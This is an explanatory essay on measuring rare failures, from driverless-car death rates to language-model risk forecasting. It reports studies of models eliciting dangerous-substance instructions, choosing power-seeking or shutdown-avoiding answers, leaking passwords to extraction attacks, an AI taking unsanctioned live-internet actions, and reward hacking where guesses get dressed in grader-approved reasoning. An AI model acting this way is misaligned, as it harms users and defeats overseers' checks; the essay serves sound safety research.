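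The record is not yet enough to answer the question about deaths. Waymo's category of "serious injury or worse" combines deaths with serious injuries, which are more common, so the 95% reduction is weak evidence about deaths alone. At the national rate for human drivers, about 2.9 deaths would be expected in 270 million miles, with a 5.3% chance of none. Even a record with no deaths would therefore fall just short of the 95% standard. With one death, the required distance rises to 435 million miles.

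If driverless cars really have an 80% lower death rate than human drivers, they would have an 87% chance of passing a test that allows two deaths in about 580 million miles. Waymo added about 50 million miles between the end of March and the end of June 2026. At that pace, it would reach 580 million in early 2028. If the human death rate on the streets where Waymo operates is half the national rate, the required distances all double.

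More miles of the same kind also can't show how the cars will perform elsewhere. Waymo is preparing to open in four more cities, testing on motorways in Dallas and moving its software to a new car model. Each step changes either the conditions or the policy that produced the record.

The risk of some disasters depends more on how long a fleet has been operating than on how many miles it has driven. Kalra and Paddock mention crashes caused by cyberattacks, and a faulty software update could also affect every car at once. A thousand cars driving for one day cover the same distance as one car driving for a thousand days, but they encounter far fewer updates and attacks. For this kind of risk, 270 million miles driven by one fleet provide only a few years of evidence.

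### Probabilities too small to sample

The developer of a language model can do more than count failures, because it can also change the inputs and inspect the numbers inside the model. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) tests whether these advantages help estimate the probabilities of outputs too rare to find by random sampling.

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives every possible next token a score. Wu and Hilton used three small models that always chose the token with the highest score, so all the randomness came from the input. They drew inputs from eight distributions, such as random English words or fragments of computer code, and asked how often a model would choose a given token. They first ran each model on about 4.3 billion inputs per distribution to find the true probabilities,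 then picked tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Each estimation method was limited to about 65,000 runs of the model, so ordinary sampling would almost always miss the chosen token.

Their first approach was importance sampling, which made tokens that raised the target's score more common in the inputs. One version adjusted each position separately. Another changed one token at a time in a random walk guided by the target's score, so it could find combinations of tokens that raised the score together. The first version did better on the smaller models and the second on the larger ones, probably because larger models respond more to such combinations.

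The second approach needs no example of the rare output. Just before a model scores the tokens, it represents the input as a long list of numbers. Wu and Hilton split this list into two uncorrelated parts and combined each first part with every second part, including those from other inputs, so n inputs give n² artificial cases. Suppose a token gets the highest score only when both parts are unusual, and each part is unusual once in 30,000 inputs. Among 65,000 inputs, about two have an unusual first part and about two others have an unusual second part, but probably none has both. Combining all the parts produces four or five such cases among 4.3 billion, which correctly suggests a probability of about one in 900 million.

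This calculation requires the parts to be independent, and uncorrelated parts can still be dependent. If the two parts tend to be unusual at the same time, the estimate will be too low, as with Butler and Finelli's redundant aircraft programs.

Importance sampling gave the best estimates, followed by the recombination method. A simpler method that fitted a bell curve to the scores was barely better than giving the same answer for every token. Wu and Hilton scored each estimate q of a true probability p by

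p/q − ln(p/q) − 1.

The penalty is 6.7 for an estimate ten times too low and 1.4 for one ten times too high, so underestimating a risk counts more heavily than overestimating it. Each method's estimates were also adjusted before scoring, using the true probabilities of other tokens. A developer who knows none of the true probabilities could not make that adjustment and should expect less accurate results.

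Some researchers remain interested in methods that do not search for failures, because a search may have no realistic chance of finding one. A cryptographic hash function scrambles its input so thoroughly that nobody can find an input that gives a chosen output, yet the probability of that output is easy to calculate by treating the function as random. A model that misbehaved only on a trigger nobody could find would present a similar difficulty.

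Single tokens are very different from the behaviour that worries developers, which may involve long answers or actions in the world. The inputs were also artificial, with each token drawn independently. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) continues this work by searching over a model's internal numbers instead of text, which is discrete and so harder to change gradually. It emphasises that finding one failure does not show how probable failures are.

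### Forecasting from the riskiest queries

Language models usually pick each word partly at random, so the same query may get a harmless answer 9,999 times and a harmful one once. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) calls the chance that a query produces a given behaviour the query's elicitation probability. Unlike fifty clean trials of R, a thousand queries that all got harmless answers can have very different elicitation probabilities, and the highest ones show how close the model came to failing.

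Jones and colleagues convert each elicitation probability p into a score,

ψ = −ln(−ln p),

which rises as p rises. Extreme value theory suggests that for many distributions the share S of queries above a high score ψ follows a straight line on a logarithmic scale:

ln S = aψ + b,

where a is negative. They fit this line to the ten highest scores in a test and extend it. Since one query in n corresponds to S = 1/n, its forecast score is

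Q(n) = −(ln n + b)/a,

and its forecast elicitation probability is exp(−exp(−Q(n))).

Under the formula, each tenfold increase in the number of queries divides −ln p by the same factor. Suppose the highest elicitation probability is one in 100 million among 100 queries and one in 10,000 among 1,000 queries. The exponent of ten has halved from −8 to −4, and the forecast is that it will halve again with each further tenfold increase.

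| One query in | Elicitation probability |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.000001% |
| 1,000 | 0.01% |
| 10,000 | 1% |
| 100,000 | 10% |
| 1,000,000 | 32% |

A developer who ran 1,000 such queries once each would almost certainly see no harmful answer. But according to the forecast, a deployment with 100,000 queries will probably include a query that produces a harmful answer about 10% of the times it is run.

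Jones and colleagues tested the method on four Claude models, using automatically written queries that asked how to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They made forecasts from as few as 100 queries and compared them with results from up to 90,000 queries, or up to 500,000 for the chance of at least one harmful answer. The alternative in the last column fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the highest ones.

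| Quantity forecast | Average error, in powers of ten | Average error with the bell curve |
|---|---|---|
| Highest elicitation probability | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of queries above a threshold | 0.76 to 0.84 | 3.31 to 4.04 |
| Chance of at least one harmful answer, from 1,000 queries | 1.3 | 2.5 |

An error of 1.7 powers of ten is a factor of 50, but 72% of the forecasts of the highest elicitation probability came within a factor of ten. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% missed by an average of at least 3.5 powers of ten, so the method was usually fairly accurate but occasionally very wrong. The method underestimated 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the bell curve.

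Many queries together can be likely to elicit at least one harmful answer even when each query is very unlikely to do so. If 100,000 queries each have a one in 100,000 chance of eliciting a harmful answer, the chance of at least one is 63%.

To save computation, most of these tests measured the probability of one specific answer or keyword. A model can give the same harmful information in many different wordings, so Jones and colleagues also sampled complete answers from one model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. The average error in this test was 0.17 powers of ten, or a factor of 1.5. But the test was smaller and left out very low probabilities, which repeated sampling could not measure.

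They then gave a model 100,000 different sets of instructions, such as to act as a health assistant, and asked it multiple-choice questions about seeking power or avoiding shutdown. The forecast of its highest probability of choosing the misaligned answer was off by 0.05 on average. The error was 0.14 on questions where that probability had stayed below one half throughout the test, which are the ones a developer would need a forecast for. A model may also act differently in a real task than its answers to such questions suggest.

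None of these tests extrapolated to the billions of queries that a popular model receives. Jones and colleagues expect the line to continue, but checking this directly would be too expensive. They also assumed that test and deployment queries come from the same distribution, whereas people who want harmful answers will change their queries until one works.

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) calculates the chance that at least one of n new queries will exceed a given risk as 1 − Fⁿ, where F is the share of queries at or below that risk. Its test made forecasts from 30% of 7,725 queries and treated the other 70% as the deployment. The deployment was therefore only a little more than twice the size of the sample used to forecast it, a much shorter extrapolation than those of Jones and colleagues.

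### Training a model to fail predictably

Forecasts from a straight line through the highest test scores can be badly wrong. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) applied this kind of forecast to real user prompts marked as toxic and measured the probability that a model's reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models tested.

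They trace the error to several sources. The highest scores in a small test are partly luck, which usually raises the forecast slightly and which no training can remove. The true relationship may also curve away from the line. Worst of all, the test may lack a rare kind of input that occurs in deployment.

Schwarzer and Niekum designed a password game with this last problem. A language model is given a secret password and told never to reveal it, and users try to extract it. Most of their prompts are moderately difficult, but 0.32% are strong attacks found by a computer search. A test of 44 prompts has a 13% chance of including at least one strong attack, while a deployment with 891 prompts has a 94% chance.

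If a model's behaviour on common prompts carries little information about its behaviour on rare ones, no method can forecast the rare behaviour from common prompts alone. Schwarzer and Niekum therefore change the model. During training, they repeatedly split a large set of prompts into a small test and a large simulated deployment, make a forecast from the test, compare it with the highest scores in the deployment, and adjust the model to reduce the forecast's squared error.

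A model can become more predictable by becoming reliably bad. In one version of the password game that had no protection against this, the squared error fell from 2.9 to 0.33, but the highest probability of leaking the password rose from about 11% to more than 50%. The main version of the method therefore blocks any part of an adjustment that would raise a prompt's risk score.

With this protection, training reduced the squared forecast error on new passwords about 60-fold. Training the model directly to leak less reduced the error less than sixfold. In a second experiment, an agent had to cross a grid without stepping on traps, which appeared in only 0.15% of layouts. Here the method reduced the error 14-fold, and training the agent to earn more reward reduced it 15-fold. After a correction to the forecasts, fitted on the training layouts, the reductions were 52-fold for the method and 26-fold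 for reward training.

The result for the password game is less useful than it looks because both kinds of training also lowered the highest probability of a leak by about 40 powers of ten, and a developer hardly needs an accurate forecast of a risk that small. A more practical test used a version that improves the forecast while changing the model as little as possible. It reduced the squared error by a factor of 4.4 in the password game and 3.2 on the toxic prompts, so the typical error roughly halved. The forecast improved for 33 of the 40 new sets of toxic prompts.

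Training against a score can also lower the score without making the model safer. The score in the password game measured only the first token of the reply, so a model could have learned to leak the password later in the reply. Schwarzer and Niekum checked 8,064 longer replies from a larger model. The model leaked the password in 388 of them before training, including 170 leaks after the first token, and in none after training.

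The method still requires someone to know what the rare inputs look like. The strong attacks and the layouts with traps were rare in each small test, but the training data contained plenty of both. The new passwords and layouts also came with the same kinds of attack and trap as the training data. The forecast would still omit any kind of failure that the training data lacked. The largest model trained had 8 billion parameters, so the results may not carry over to the much larger models that companies deploy.

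### Ten runs out of 122

Some unwanted behaviour is common enough in tests to count directly. In August 2026, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems, reported that an AI system took unsanctioned actions on the live internet in 10 of 122 runs, or 8.2%. Its normal safeguards were off.

The Wilson interval shows how precise that figure is. It contains every rate p that is close enough to the observed one, meaning that

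|0.082 − p| ≤ 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/122).

This gives a range from about 4.5% to 14.4% at the 95% level. A simpler interval, which uses the observed rate in place of p in the square root, runs from 3.3% to 13.1%. The Wilson interval is more reliable for small counts. When no events are observed, the simpler interval contains only zero, which wrongly implies that the test proved the behaviour impossible.

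Both intervals assume the runs are independent. If many runs repeat the same few tasks, the results may depend heavily on which tasks the testers chose, and the true uncertainty is larger. Even if the runs are independent, the uncertainty is too large to compare models closely. A later model with 5 such runs out of 122 would look twice as safe, but chance could easily produce that difference.

Even if this figure were exact, the rate in ordinary use would also depend on how often real tasks offer an opportunity for such actions and what share of attempts the safeguards miss. If one ordinary task in 1,000 offers an opportunity like those in the test and the safeguards stop 90% of attempts, the rate is 0.082 × 0.001 × 0.1, or about one in 120,000 tasks. If one task in ten offers an opportunity and the safeguards stop half of all attempts, the rate is about one in 240.

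These two answers differ by a factor of 500, whereas the ends of the Wilson interval differ by a factor of about three. More runs of the same test would narrow the interval but wouldn't help anyone choose between the two answers. Multiplying the rates is an approximation, because an agent that is blocked by a safeguard may try something else. The test measures what a system does when nothing stops it. Developers need that information to design safeguards, but the safeguards need separate tests.

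### Right answers for the wrong reasons

Luck is also a problem during training. A model rewarded only for a correct final answer gets the same reward for a lucky guess as for sound reasoning.

*Learning to Generalize from Sparse and Underspecified Rewards* (Agarwal and Norouzi, 2019) illustrates this problem with a blind agent in a maze. The agent receives instructions such as "Right, Up, Up, Right" and gets a reward of 1 if it reaches the goal. Some routes reach the goal without following the instructions, and they earn the full reward every time the agent tries them in that maze, so repetition does not average out the luck. The mistake shows only when the agent gets new instructions.

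The same thing happens when a model answers questions by writing a short program that searches a table. If the question is which nation won the most silver medals, the model might write a program that picks the nation with the most gold medals, and the answer will still be right whenever the same nation leads in both.

Google's method, Meta Reward Learning, adds a second reward that depends on features of the agent's actions. An outer search adjusts this reward so that an agent trained on it does as well as possible on a separate set of questions. Programs that succeed by accident tend to fail on those questions, so the search lowers their reward. Singh, Lewis and Barto searched for reward functions in a similar way, but judged them by fitness instead of performance on new questions.

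The method improved on earlier results by 1.2% and 2.4% on two standard sets of questions about tables. Those gains also include the effect of a new exploration method that collected many different successful programs, so they don't measure how much harm accidental success had done. The separate questions must also include some on which the correct program and the accidentally successful one give different answers. If the leader in gold medals also leads in silver in every table, no search can distinguish a program that picks the leader in gold from one that picks the leader in silver.

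Suppose a language model that writes out its reasoning makes 1,000 attempts at multiple-choice questions. It reasons soundly in 300 attempts and is right in 90% of them. It guesses in the other 700 and is right in 25%. It then receives 270 rewards for sound reasoning and 175 for guesses, so 39% of its rewards go to guesses. Sound reasoning is still rewarded more often per attempt, and training on many different questions will favour it. On hard questions, guessing can be rewarded more often. For example, if the answer is a whole number from 1 to 20 and sound reasoning finds it only 2% of the time, guessing succeeds 5% of the time.

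One remedy is to reward the steps as well as the answer. Suppose a grader checks the reasoning behind every correct answer, approving 10% of the guesses and rejecting 5% of the sound solutions. The model then receives about 257 rewards for sound reasoning and 18 for guesses, and guesses' share of the rewards falls from 39% to about 6%.

However, the grader's errors add up over a long solution. If it wrongly rejects 5% of sound steps, it will reject at least one step in about 40% of sound ten-step solutions. A learner may then avoid long or unfamiliar methods, even where they work best. Rewarding each approved step can instead encourage needlessly long solutions, because twenty trivial steps that don't solve the problem can receive more total reward than ten that do.

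The grader's 10% error rate also applies only to the guesses the model makes before training. Some kinds of faulty reasoning will get past the grader more often than others, and training makes those kinds more common. If the model learns to present every guess with reasoning that the grader approves, checking the steps no longer filters out lucky guesses. A developer can look for this by having a second grader that isn't used in training check a sample of the approved solutions.

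Even a perfect grader sees only the steps the model writes down. A model could guess the answer and then write a valid argument for it, and the grader would rightly approve every step even though the model didn't use them to find the answer.
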